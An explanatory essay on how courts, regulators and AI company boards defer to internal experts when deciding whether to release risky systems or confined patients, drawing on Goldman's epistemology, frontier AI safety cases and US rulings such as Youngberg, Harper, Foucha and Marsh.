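# Deference to Internal Experts in Release Decisions for High-Risk AI Systems

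## What deference to internal experts means, and who decides on a release

Deference to internal experts is one way to decide whether something dangerous may leave controlled conditions. The decision-maker accepts the safety judgment of specialists who work for the organisation in question, without redoing the assessment. A court may defer to a hospital's psychiatrists on whether a patient can go home, an aviation regulator may defer to an aircraft maker's engineers, and the head of an AI company may defer to its safety staff.

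A release decision is a decision to let a system out of controlled conditions, or to let out a person whom a hospital or prison holds as dangerous. The release may be full, partial or limited to the organisation's own staff. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options. It adds that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this internal deployment than about how they decide on public launches.

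An internal expert is a specialist whom the organization being judged employs or chooses, so an outside consultant whom a company picks and pays counts as one. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) uses "expert" to mean someone who has many true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. He distinguishes this from a reputational expert, whom many people believe to be an expert. A job title is evidence of reputation, so a decider who relies on it is assuming that the person also has the knowledge and skill.

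### Deferring, taking advice, delegating

Suppose a quarry's site manager must decide whether a driverless truck that has so far run only inside a fenced yard may use a road where people also walk. If she reads the safety engineer's report, compares it with what she saw at the trials and forms her own view, she is taking advice, and may disagree with him. If she tells him to open the gate whenever he is satisfied, she is delegating the decision. If she keeps the decision and signs the release herself, but accepts his judgment that the truck is safe because he is the engineer and ran the trials properly, she is deferring to him.

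In practice, taking advice, deferring and delegating can be hard to tell apart. A manager who has never rejected her engineer's report may think she is taking advice when she is really deferring, and a board that always signs off has come close to delegating. Unlike someone who delegates, a person who defers still answers for the result and could still say no.

Deference can also be more or less careful. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask decision-makers to mark, for each part of the justification, whether they have "direct grasp" of it or rely on "warranted deference". Direct grasp means they could reconstruct and defend the part themselves. Warranted deference means they cannot reconstruct it, but know what role it plays and state openly why they trust the people who produced it. Decision-makers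 also keep a register of gaps in their understanding, recording how well they grasp each item and whether their decision depends on grasping it. If the decision does not depend on a gap, the gap is harmless. If it does, the decision-maker must close the gap, defer with a stated reason, or decline to decide. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They wrote tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so the method remains a proposal.

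### Three parties who may defer

A court is furthest from the evidence. Judges can check whether the experts had the authority to decide, followed the required procedure and addressed what the law asks. They can also hear the experts questioned, but they can seldom rerun a test. Even when a court examines an expert's science, it relies on other experts. Goldman notes that from 1923 to 1993 the governing American test for admitting scientific testimony was whether the method was generally accepted in its field, and that when the Supreme Court replaced the test in 1993, it kept general acceptance as one of four criteria and included peer review as another.

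A regulator has its own technical staff and, depending on its powers, can demand documents, inspect a site or order further trials. But Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expect developers to continue to have more information and expertise than any AI regulator, partly because some of what developers know is tacit and hard to put into a report. A regulator that relies on industry to define good practice may also never learn enough to object.

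An institution's leadership or board can in principle see all the information. It can call in the testers, ask for another month of trials or hire a second team. Its review is limited by its members' time and training, and by the interests they share with the organisation.

### Reasons to defer, and reasons not to

One reason to defer to internal experts is that staff who built a system, or who have treated a patient for years, know things that an outsider would take a long time to learn. Experts also rely on one another. The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that scientists who write a paper together often cannot replicate each other's part of the work and have to trust one another. Internal experts also see evidence that cannot be shared freely, such as medical records, trade secrets or an unreleased model. Deferring to them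 is also faster, because a regulator that redid every analysis from scratch would delay safe systems along with dangerous ones.

Speed counts on both sides, though. Barrett and colleagues name pressure for a faster tempo as one of two reasons why safety paperwork may no longer show that anybody understands the system. (The other is that AI now writes some of the paperwork.)

Money is the most obvious reason for distrust. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove that anyone distorted a result, since companies may have paid for analyses of drugs they already expected to do well. Either way, a reader who has only the published conclusion learns less from a favourable verdict by a company-sponsored team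 than from one by a team that often reaches unfavourable verdicts.

Shared blind spots are harder to see because they can arise without bad faith. Goldman worries that a bias may run through a whole discipline, so that every additional expert a layperson consults shares it. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar problem inside organisations, which they call "pathological coherence". A justification is coherent because the people who wrote it left out awkward facts, smoothed over dissent or drew the boundary of the system too narrowly.

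### Goldman on how a novice can judge experts

The remaining objection to deference is that laypeople may be unable to tell which experts deserve it. Goldman wrote his paper against the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman considers a novice who faces two experts who disagree and has no usable opinion of her own on the subject. He argues that although she will usually lack the experts' reasons, she may still have reasons to think that one expert's are better than the other's, and he examines five possible sources of such reasons.

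She can listen to the arguments. Many of the statements in them will be "esoteric", meaning that she cannot judge whether they are true, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman treats this only as an indicator, since a practised debater can look well informed. She can also ask how many other experts agree, check each expert's credentials and reputation among people who know the field, look for interests and biases, and examine track records.

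Goldman spends most effort on the numbers, and his result bears directly on internal experts. Let H be the claim that a system is safe, and suppose an engineer, X, believes it. The weight of that evidence is a ratio: the probability that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. If a colleague, Y, agrees, the weight of the two opinions together is X's ratio multiplied by this one:

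P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to agree whether or not X is right, so the agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if Y follows X four times in ten regardless of whether X is right. Suppose X passes 80% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, so that a pass from X multiplies the odds of safety by four. Agreement from a colleague who goes along with X nine times in ten regardless leaves the multiplier at four, while agreement from an equally reliable colleague who ran separate tests raises it to sixteen. Separate tests are one way for Y's agreement to add weight. Goldman's other way is for Y to hear X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them.

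David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that dependent opinions are worthless as a general rule, and he thinks Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra does hold when Y would have agreed equally often whether the claim was true or false. It is unclear how many real colleagues fit that description, so a decider who hears that the whole safety team agrees would do well to ask how many of its members do.

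Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence of expertise, though he calls his conclusion "a cause for neither elation nor gloom". Only an astronomer can predict today that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there can check the prediction on the day. Someone who is repeatedly right about such predictions must know something about the subject. The method works well for judging mechanics and doctors but badly for rare disasters, because a team can be wrong about a one-in-a-thousand failure for years before anybody finds out, and a new kind of system has no record at all.

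Levy is more pessimistic. He agrees that people use criteria like these, but thinks the criteria only extend a person's existing trust to new sources, so someone who starts out trusting the wrong people will apply them and stay wrong. Judging whether experts are suitably independent of one another also takes expertise in the field, because in good science experts properly rely on one another a great deal. His examples are public disputes such as climate change, but a court or regulator, unlike a citizen, can compel documents and appoint its own expert. In another respect, release decisions are harder than the case Goldman imagined, in which a novice compares two rival experts. A board that decides on a release often hears from a single team, and nobody present has the job of challenging it.

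### Safety cases

The safety case is one attempt to make internal judgment easier to examine. For Buhl and colleagues, it is an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, and they presume the system unsafe until the argument is convincing. The quarry's engineer might claim that the truck is safe enough to use the shared road in daylight at up to 15 kilometres an hour. He argues that it detects a person at 50 metres and needs only 10 to stop, citing two thousand staged crossings with a dummy and brake tests on wet gravel. A mechanic then points out that the dummy always wore a reflective vest, which visiting drivers don't wear. Her remark is a defeater, a reason that, if true, would undermine a claim in the case. If the truck were the size of a toy, the engineer could simply argue that it is too light to hurt anyone.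 That would be an inability argument, which claims that a system lacks the capability needed to cause the harm. Buhl and colleagues thought this kind of argument could serve for the AI systems of 2024.

Engineers have formal notations for such arguments and methods for attacking them. Reviewers can also protect themselves from the developer's framing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) advises estimating the remaining risk before reading the developer's own estimate. It is less certain that safety cases make anything safer. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think they are effective, but that there is little empirical evidence and critics fear a false sense of assurance. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute concede that nobody can yet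 write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system.

### The chain of decision at a frontier AI company

At a frontier AI company, a release decision usually has several stages. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with the company's capability thresholds, the levels at which its policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. They report the tests and safety judgments in a system card, which the company publishes with the model. An advisory group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. An executive, often the chief executive, makes the decision. The board, or one of its committees, sits above the executive and may receive the results and may have the power to intervene.

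Each link relies on the one before it. The executive reads a recommendation written by people who read the testers' report, and a doubt that the testers gave a paragraph can be reduced to a phrase in the recommendation.

Companies differ a good deal in how much of this chain they write down. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Ten of the twelve scored 50% or more for setting out how they make go/no-go decisions. The policies gave much less detail on how a decision could be challenged. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. The scores cover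 what companies had published by late 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and actual practice may be better or worse. For internal deployment, Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that governance of release decisions is largely absent.

### Five questions for comparing cases

Courts, regulators and companies work under very different rules, but five questions apply to all of them.

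1. Did the experts examine the question that the decider had to settle? The quarry's engineer studied whether the truck stops for a dummy in a vest, while the manager needed to know about everyone who uses the road. Barrett and colleagues make this a condition on all the rest, since a person can understand every part of a justification that answers the wrong question.
2. Who could overrule the experts, and on what grounds? The power may exist only on paper. It may also run the other way, when a leader overrules staff who advised against release.
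3. Must somebody show that the system is safe, or must somebody else prove that it is dangerous? When the evidence is poor, this often settles the outcome by itself.
4. Who outside the organisation can see the evidence? In a court case the other side may get to read it. Among the twelve AI developers, Stelling and colleagues found none that committed itself to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.
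5. Can anyone undo an error? A company that hosts its model can withdraw it, at some cost. It cannot call back a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) it has let others download, and no one can reverse a death.

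## Hospitals and prisons: when courts accept the staff doctors' judgment

People held in hospitals and prisons can sue them, so American judges have often had to decide how far to trust the institution's own doctors. Their main rule for institutional care is the professional-judgment standard, under which a court asks whether a qualified person really made the decision as a professional would, not whether it was the best decision. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), a case about the care of a man whom nobody proposed to release.

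### The professional-judgment standard

Nicholas Romeo had a profound intellectual disability and could not talk. At 33 he had the mental capacity of an 18-month-old. His parents looked after him in Philadelphia until his father died in 1974. His mother could not control his violence alone, and at her request a county court committed him to Pennsylvania's Pennhurst State School and Hospital. He hurt himself there, and other residents hurt him. In 1976 his mother sued the superintendent and two other administrators, alleging at least 63 injuries. She later added claims that staff restrained him for long periods and gave him no suitable training.

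A jury found for the administrators, but a federal appeals court ordered a new trial, and its judges disagreed on the test. The majority wanted the state to show "compelling necessity" for restraining a resident and "substantial necessity" for failing to keep him safe. Chief Judge Seitz thought a court should only make certain that someone had exercised professional judgment, and should not choose among acceptable options.

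The U.S. Supreme Court adopted Seitz's test. Romeo had a constitutional right to reasonable safety, freedom from unreasonable restraint, and the minimal training needed for both. But courts had to presume that a professional's decision about these matters was valid. To overcome that presumption, Romeo had to show a "substantial departure from accepted professional judgment, practice, or standards", so large that it showed the person responsible had not based the decision on professional judgment.

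A doctor who orders arm restraints for an hour a day is not liable if restraint is an accepted option, even if most of her colleagues would have tried a drug first. A doctor who orders the same restraints to punish a patient for complaining can be liable, because he has not exercised professional judgment. Outside experts can still testify, but an expert's claim that he would have done better is not enough to win the case. The trial judge had excluded testimony from two professionals who would have said that Romeo needed more or different training. The Supreme Court saw no reason to keep such evidence out, since it might help to show a departure from accepted practice.

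"Professional" here means anyone competent by education, training or experience to make the particular decision. Employees without formal training may make day-to-day decisions if qualified people supervise them.

The Court's reasons were mostly practical. Judges and juries are no better qualified than professionals to make these decisions, and federal courts should interfere as little as possible in the running of state institutions. Places like Pennhurst were often overcrowded and understaffed, one professional might have to decide about many residents in a day, and staff should not have to make every decision in fear of a damages claim. But heavy caseloads also weaken the case for deference, because someone who decides about many residents in a day has less time to exercise the judgment that the court will presume.

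*Youngberg* concerned the conditions in which a person is held. Romeo did not challenge his commitment, and he conceded that no amount of training would make his release possible. The justices weighed the rule in a setting where several kinds of care might be acceptable and a bad choice could often be changed the following week. Courts have since applied it well beyond that setting, in disputes as different as foster care and dismissal from graduate school.

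### When a staff doctor may be the neutral decision-maker

In *Parham v. J. R.* (1979), three years before *Youngberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court settled who may decide that a child belongs in a mental hospital. In Georgia, parents could ask a state hospital to admit their child, and the superintendent could agree if he found a mental illness that the hospital could suitably treat. A lower federal court had ruled that the child must have an adversarial hearing before an impartial tribunal.

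The Supreme Court reversed. It accepted that parents might be wrong and that a "neutral factfinder" must therefore check their request, but it held that a doctor on the hospital's own staff could do this under certain conditions. The doctor must be free to judge the child's condition independently and must have the power to refuse admission. He must interview the child and look into the child's background through every available source, such as parents, schools and social agencies. Equally independent reviews must follow periodically.

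Some evidence indicated that Georgia's staff used their power to refuse admission. Admissions staff at the Atlanta hospital rejected about a quarter of the referrals from community clinics. The majority acknowledged that hospitals in some places might press their doctors to admit children who did not need it, but said nothing in the record showed this happening in Georgia.

Getting out of the hospital was harder. The lower court had found that 46 of the children, from a group that numbered 140 in December 1975, could be treated in "less drastic" settings than a hospital. J. R., one of the boys who brought the case, had lived in seven foster homes before the hospital admitted him at age 7, and the Supreme Court acknowledged some evidence that he had stayed longer because the state could not find him another foster home. A doctor's freedom to judge whether a patient needs treatment does not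 help much when there is nowhere else to send the patient. The justices left the lower court to decide whether the hospitals' periodic reviews were good enough to justify keeping a child.

### An in-house panel

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Washington v. Harper* (1990) dealt with forced medication. Walter Harper, who was serving a robbery sentence in Washington State, had voluntarily taken antipsychotic drugs for several years before refusing them in November 1982. He was then in the Special Offender Center, an institution for convicts with serious mental disorders. Under the Center's rules, a psychiatrist could medicate him against his will only with the approval of a panel made up of a psychiatrist, a psychologist and the associate superintendent, none of whom could be treating or diagnosing him at the time. The panel had to find that he had a mental disorder and was gravely disabled or dangerous,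 and its psychiatrist had to be in the majority. Harper had a right to a day's notice, to question staff witnesses, and to have the help of a lay adviser, though not a lawyer. He could appeal to the superintendent and then to a state court.

Washington's highest court had ruled that a judge must make the decision. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, six to three. It noted that the panel members were not treating the prisoner and that nothing in the record showed institutional bias had affected the result. It also refused to presume that staff lacked independence.

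Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, found from Harper's file that the reviewing doctors were less separate from the treating doctors than they appeared. The rule excluded only doctors who were treating the prisoner at the time of the first hearing. Dr Petrich treated Harper in 1982 and recommended forced medication that October. A panel with a different psychiatrist approved seven days of it. Petrich then replaced that psychiatrist on the panel and, on December 8, joined in approving long-term medication for his own patient. A later version of the rules barred this. Petrich had also written that he added a drug partly to sedate Harper at night, so that others would not have to watch him so closely. Stevens objected to the structure of the panels because members reviewed colleagues who would later review them, and had to consider order in the prison as well as the patient's health.

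The majority cited studies in which in-house reviewers approved forced treatment less often than outside doctors did. In-house reviewers approved it in 75% of cases in Ohio and 67% at a hospital in Minnesota, while an independent doctor in Oregon agreed with it in 95% of cases and an outside psychiatrist in Ohio agreed in every case. But by the majority's own description, the outside psychiatrist in Ohio was checking the in-house reviewer's recommendations, so an insider had already screened his cases. Stevens countered with figures from New Jersey, where review by an outside psychiatrist ended or reduced 59% of dosages in 1980. After the state switched to in-house review by peers, the figure fell to 2.5%.

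These numbers support few firm conclusions. The New Jersey figures cover changes in dosage, while the other studies counted approvals of treatment, and the New Jersey figures came from a brief that a state advocacy department filed on Harper's side. Stevens himself warned that institutions adjust their practice to whoever reviews them. Most importantly, nobody checked how many of the approved patients needed the drugs, so a reviewer who always agreed may have been approving excellent decisions or may not have examined them.

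### Release: *Foucha v. Louisiana*

*Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992) arose after a judge refused to release a patient whom hospital staff had recommended for discharge. In 1984, a court found Terry Foucha not guilty by reason of insanity of aggravated burglary and illegally firing a gun, and sent him to a secure state hospital. The superintendent recommended his release in 1988. A three-member hospital panel reported that he had shown no sign of mental illness since he arrived, and recommended discharging him on the conditions that he be on probation, avoid drugs and alcohol, attend a substance-abuse clinic, take random urine tests, and have or seek a job.

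The trial judge then consulted the two doctors who had examined Foucha before his trial. They agreed that he was no longer ill, and one testified that he had probably suffered a temporary psychosis brought on by drugs. But Foucha had an antisocial personality, which the doctor thought was untreatable and did not consider a mental disease, and he had been in several fights at the hospital. The doctor would say only that he would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that Foucha would not be dangerous. Louisiana law required the patient to prove that he was safe, and the judge sent Foucha back to the hospital.

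In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It held that a state may confine someone acquitted by reason of insanity only while he is both mentally ill and dangerous. The majority also objected that no witness had said positively that Foucha would be a danger, and that the state had not had to prove anything. If the state had borne the burden of proof, the doctors' reluctance to certify whether he was dangerous would have freed him. Justice O'Connor, one of the five, wrote separately to stress that the ruling covered only Louisiana's scheme.

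The hospital panel's report also made no express finding on whether Foucha was dangerous, although it said that determining this was the panel's job. The panel did establish that he was not mentally ill, and on the Supreme Court's reading that was enough to free him. *Insanity Acquittees with Resolved Substance-Induced Psychosis* (2023) describes a later Louisiana case, *State v. Edwards*, in which a trial court followed *Foucha* and ordered the release of a person whose psychosis had ended, despite clear and convincing evidence of continuing danger. The state's highest court declined to intervene in 2022.

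### How good are predictions of danger?

Hospital staff may soon find out that they wrongly released a patient, but they usually never learn that they wrongly kept one, because a confined patient has no chance to show that he would have been harmless. An exception arose in New York after *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the state could not keep a man in a secure hospital after his prison sentence ended without the safeguards it gave other people facing commitment. The state then moved nearly a thousand patients, whom hospital staff had kept as dangerous, from secure hospitals to ordinary civil ones. The researchers Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza followed them up and found much less violence than the staff's judgment had implied.

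The move makes an unusually good test because a court ruling caused it, rather than doctors picking out the patients who seemed to be improving. That selection normally skews comparisons between people released and people kept. However, the patients went to other hospitals, where staff still watched and treated them, so their good behaviour is only indirect evidence of how they would have behaved at home. Some had also aged during years in custody and may have been more dangerous when they were first locked up. The study is therefore better evidence that staff held people too long than that they were wrong to lock them up.

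Seventeen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court considered the same kind of prediction in a death penalty case, *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983). A Texas jury had convicted Barefoot of murdering a police officer and, before he could be sentenced to death, had to decide whether he would probably commit further violence. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him answered the prosecutors' hypothetical questions and said that he would, and one put the chance at 100%. The American Psychiatric Association supported Barefoot's argument that psychiatrists cannot predict future violence reliably enough.

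In *Barefoot v. Estelle*, the majority allowed psychiatrists to predict a defendant's future dangerousness. It saw no convincing evidence that such predictions were almost entirely unreliable, and it trusted cross-examination and opposing experts to expose their weaknesses. This was not quite deference, since the jurors were free to disbelieve the psychiatrists. Justice Blackmun dissented, arguing that such testimony is wrong two times out of three. He could accept that error rate in a routine lawsuit over money but not when a life was at stake.

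The two-in-three figure comes from research on people in institutions who had already been violent and had a diagnosis of mental illness, and it covers only predictions that someone would be violent. Suppose that 100 patients come up for release and 10 of them would go on to hurt someone. The doctors correctly flag 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag 16 of the other 90, so two in three of the 24 people they flag would have hurt nobody. Yet a flagged patient is more than three times as likely to be violent as a patient picked at random, and only 2 of the 76 patients the doctors cleared are dangerous. Predictions this accurate could reasonably decide who gets extra supervision, but they are a poor basis for confining all 24 people indefinitely, and they don't justify telling a jury that the chance of violence is 100%.

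### Judgment exercised and judgment correct

A court applying the professional-judgment standard might not detect any of this error. It compares the doctor's decision with accepted practice, so if most psychiatrists overestimate danger, a doctor who does the same has not departed from that practice. Goldman's worry about a bias that runs through a whole discipline applies fully here, because the discipline itself sets the standard.

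Fear of blame probably makes doctors err toward keeping patients too long. A doctor whose patient leaves and kills someone may face an inquiry, while a doctor who keeps a harmless patient for another year faces, at most, a complaint from the patient. The majority in *Parham* acknowledged that doctors sometimes err from "an overabundance of caution". *Youngberg* makes it harder for patients to sue staff over restraint or neglect inside the institution, but it does not protect staff from the anger of a victim's family after a bad release. If anything, it lowers the risk to staff of keeping a patient.

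The strength of this push is uncertain, and it does not always decide the outcome. Foucha's hospital and its superintendent both recommended releasing him, but the judge was more cautious and kept him confined.

That case helps the defenders of deference, who mainly reply that judges would do worse. A judge who holds a hearing still has to make a medical decision without medical training. In *Parham* the majority cited studies of commitment hearings, which averaged 3.8 minutes in one study and 9.2 minutes in two others. In that time the judge can do little except follow the doctor, so the patient gets much the same decision with a court's authority behind it. Hearings also take psychiatrists away from patients. According to the American Psychiatric Association, the average hospital staff psychiatrist already spent only 47% of his time on direct care.

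This is a good argument against replacing doctors with judges, but Stevens pointed out in *Harper* that the choice was between biased and unbiased decision-makers. An outside psychiatrist has the training that a judge lacks and isn't responsible for keeping the ward quiet. He also sees less of the patient, which was the majority's reason for preferring insiders, and a bad release could damage his reputation too. The New Jersey figures are flawed, but they suggest that such a doctor can change a great many decisions if he reviews the treatment itself rather than a colleague's judgment of it.

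## Dams and nuclear waste: when courts accept an agency's own experts

American judges defer to a federal agency's scientists much as they defer to a hospital's doctors. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a judge usually sets aside an agency's technical decision only if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious", so the judge asks only whether the agency weighed the relevant facts and reached a reasonable conclusion. The leading case on whose experts an agency may rely on is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), which concerned a dam that the government was already building.

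### The Elk Creek Dam

The Rogue River in southwest Oregon floods often and is one of the country's best fishing rivers. In 1962 Congress authorised the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds federal dams and waterways, to put three dams in the river's basin. The Corps finished Lost Creek Dam in 1977 and Applegate Dam in 1981. The third, on a tributary called Elk Creek, would stand 238 feet high and cost about $100 million.

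The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement before a major project, but not to choose the least harmful option. The Corps published one for Elk Creek in 1971 and a supplement in 1980. Its computer models predicted that the dam might at times warm the Rogue by one or two degrees Fahrenheit and make it slightly cloudier. In 1979 the Corps compared the models' predictions for Lost Creek with measurements taken after that dam opened, and became more confident in the models. It concluded that the two dams together might sometimes spoil the fishing but that Elk Creek would have no major effect on fish production in the Rogue.

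In October 1985 four Oregon groups, among them fly-fishers and river guides, sued to stop construction. They relied on a federal soil survey and, more importantly, on an internal memo by two biologists at Oregon's Department of Fish and Wildlife. The biologists had drawn on a draft study of Lost Creek Dam. They estimated that warming the river by one degree Celsius in January would cut the survival of young spring chinook salmon by 60 to 80%. They also reported that 76% of the fall chinook in 1979 and 32% in 1980 had died before spawning. They suspected that Lost Creek Dam had contributed, but admitted they had not found the cause.

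The Corps replied in a January 1986 report. Its staff accepted the biological reasoning but thought the biologists had exaggerated the danger. Nobody had validated the state's model, and state scientists had since lowered their own estimate of the loss to between 30 and 40%. By the Corps's calculations, Elk Creek Dam would usually cool the Rogue or leave its temperature unchanged, and would warm it by at most 0.6 degrees Celsius. Operators could also draw water from five levels of the reservoir to control the temperature downstream. No similar outbreak among salmon had followed the closing of Applegate Dam, and some fish in the Rogue had died before spawning even before Lost Creek Dam closed.

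The Corps also hired two outside scientists to review the state's draft study. One found "considerable statistical inaccuracies" and too much speculation in what he otherwise considered very good work. The other liked the study better but doubted that comparing years before and after the dam would settle anything.

The trial judge thought the Corps had acted reasonably. A federal appeals court disagreed, because it considered the new information "probably accurate" and thought the Corps's experts had not examined it carefully enough.

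### Why the justices sided with the Corps

The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. The Oregon groups had argued that whether the new information was "significant" was a legal question for judges to decide. Justice Stevens wrote for the Court that the dispute was about facts, such as how warm the river would get and why the salmon had died, and that resolving it took technical expertise. When specialists disagree, he wrote, an agency may rely on "the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts", even if a judge would have found the other side more convincing.

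Judges still had to read the evidence. Stevens wrote that they should not defer automatically, and he went through the temperature figures and the salmon deaths himself, much as he did with Walter Harper's medical file a year later. He also thought that the Corps had to take a "hard look" at the memo, whatever it concluded. If everything in the two documents had been both new and accurate, the Corps would have had to write another supplement.

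Some of Stevens's reasons are stronger than others. The Corps's answer on temperature was specific, and the state's own scientists had already moved partway towards it. But he also discounted the memo because its authors had not promptly told the Corps about their concerns, and because their department remained neutral on the dam. The biologists had written the memo to persuade the department to drop that neutrality. Two employees may fail to change their employer's position because their evidence is weak, or because the employer is cautious.

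Stevens called the Corps's two reviewers independent, but the Corps had picked and paid them, so they were internal experts too, though they did praise parts of a study that the Corps wanted to discredit. He also said little about the Corps judging the risks of its own dam. The Corps had no profit at stake, because Congress had ordered the project, but it had already bought 26,000 acres and built a third of the dam.

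The Corps never finished the dam. In 2008 it cut a notch through the concrete so that fish could pass. Since the reservoir never filled, nobody learned whether the biologists or the Corps had been right about the water temperature.

### Nuclear waste and the "zero-release" assumption

At Elk Creek, the Corps could check its models against a finished dam nearby. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, estimated that no radioactive material would escape from a permanent underground store for nuclear waste. No such store existed, so the Commission could not check its estimate against one.

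The Commission had compiled a table of the environmental effects of producing and disposing of nuclear fuel, so that licensing boards did not have to work them out again for each plant. The original table had no figure for the long-term effects of storing the most dangerous solid waste, because staff believed that someone would develop the technology to isolate it. In 1976 the Commission acknowledged that the risk of a long-term failure was uncertain, but suggested that research would soon resolve most of the uncertainty. In the 1977 version of the table, it stated outright that the waste would stay buried and have no effect on the environment. Under that rule, licensing boards did not need to discuss the matter further.

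The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the assumption and won in the appeals court. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent in *Baltimore G. & E. Co. v. NRDC* (1983). Justice O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions within its own field "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential". She also gave narrower reasons, including that the assumption was one line in a long table. Ballotpedia's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* notes that the Court also relied on the Commission's cautious estimates elsewhere and its openness about the scientific uncertainty.

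It is odd for courts to defer most where the experts know least, because we usually trust specialists for having seen how such systems behave, and nobody had seen a sealed store hold waste for thousands of years. O'Connor's argument makes more sense as a claim about who should choose when the science can't settle a question. She called the assumption a "policy judgment", and Congress had given such judgments to the Commission rather than to judges. That is a reason to let the Commission decide, but it doesn't make the waste more likely to stay contained.

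The Commission's forecast that research would soon settle things proved wrong. The United States still has no permanent store for waste from its power reactors, though it has one in a New Mexico salt bed for waste from making nuclear weapons. In 2014 a drum burst there and a small amount of radioactive material reached the surface. This does not refute the zero-release assumption, which was about a store that had already closed permanently, but the experts had not planned for such a failure.

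### Reasons given at the time

Later in June 1983, the justices ruled against an agency in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. In 1977 the Department of Transportation had ordered carmakers to install either airbags or seat belts that fastened themselves, a rule it estimated would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Carmakers chose belts for nearly all their models, and drivers could detach most of these belts and leave them off. In 1981, under a new administration, the department's road-safety agency withdrew the whole rule because it could no longer be sure that more people would wear a belt.

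All nine justices thought the agency had failed to explain why it didn't require airbags, an obvious alternative if detachable belts were the problem. Five also thought it had dismissed the detachable belts too quickly, since people who never bother to buckle up might not bother to unbuckle an automatic belt either.

The opinion lists the usual ways for an agency to fail review. It may rely on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignore an important part of the problem, give an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or reach a conclusion too implausible to be a difference of opinion. The agency must also give its reasons when it makes the decision. The justices refused to consider objections to an airbag rule that carmakers' lawyers raised in court, because the agency itself had never made them.

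An internal expert's view therefore helps an agency in court only if the agency used it when making its decision. Even correct reasoning is of little use if nobody wrote it down or if officials found the expert after the lawsuit began. A staff scientist's written objection can also hurt the agency, because it becomes part of what the judge reads.

### When the head of an agency overrules its scientists

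Staff scientists usually advise the head of the agency or department, who has the legal authority to decide. A head who disagrees with the scientists does not automatically break the law. Judges apply *State Farm* and ask whether the head gave reasons that fit the evidence.

In 2011 the Food and Drug Administration's scientists and its commissioner concluded that a morning-after pill was safe to sell without a prescription to girls of any age. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, overruled them, saying that the maker had not supplied enough data on the youngest girls. In *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), a federal judge in New York found her decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and ordered the agency to make such pills available without age limits. He could hardly have done so if the agency's staff had not already analyzed the evidence on young girls and found the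 pill safe for them.

A prominent 2026 ruling on political control of expert advice involved outside advisers rather than career staff. Since 1964 a committee of outside specialists has recommended vaccine schedules to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CBS News reported that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., fired all 17 members within months of taking office. He then appointed his own, and in January 2026 his department cut the number of vaccines it recommends for every child. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued.

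On 16 March Judge Brian Murphy temporarily blocked both the new schedule and the new appointments. CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre, reports in *Federal judge blocks Kennedy's changes to childhood vaccine policy* that he thought both changes had probably broken the Administrative Procedure Act. According to RISE Health's *Federal judge stops HHS, CDC vaccine policy overhaul*, he objected to the schedule because the CDC had abandoned decades of practice without explaining why and had relied on officials who had no legal role in vaccine policy. A year earlier, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court had repeated that an agency may change its position if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for it.

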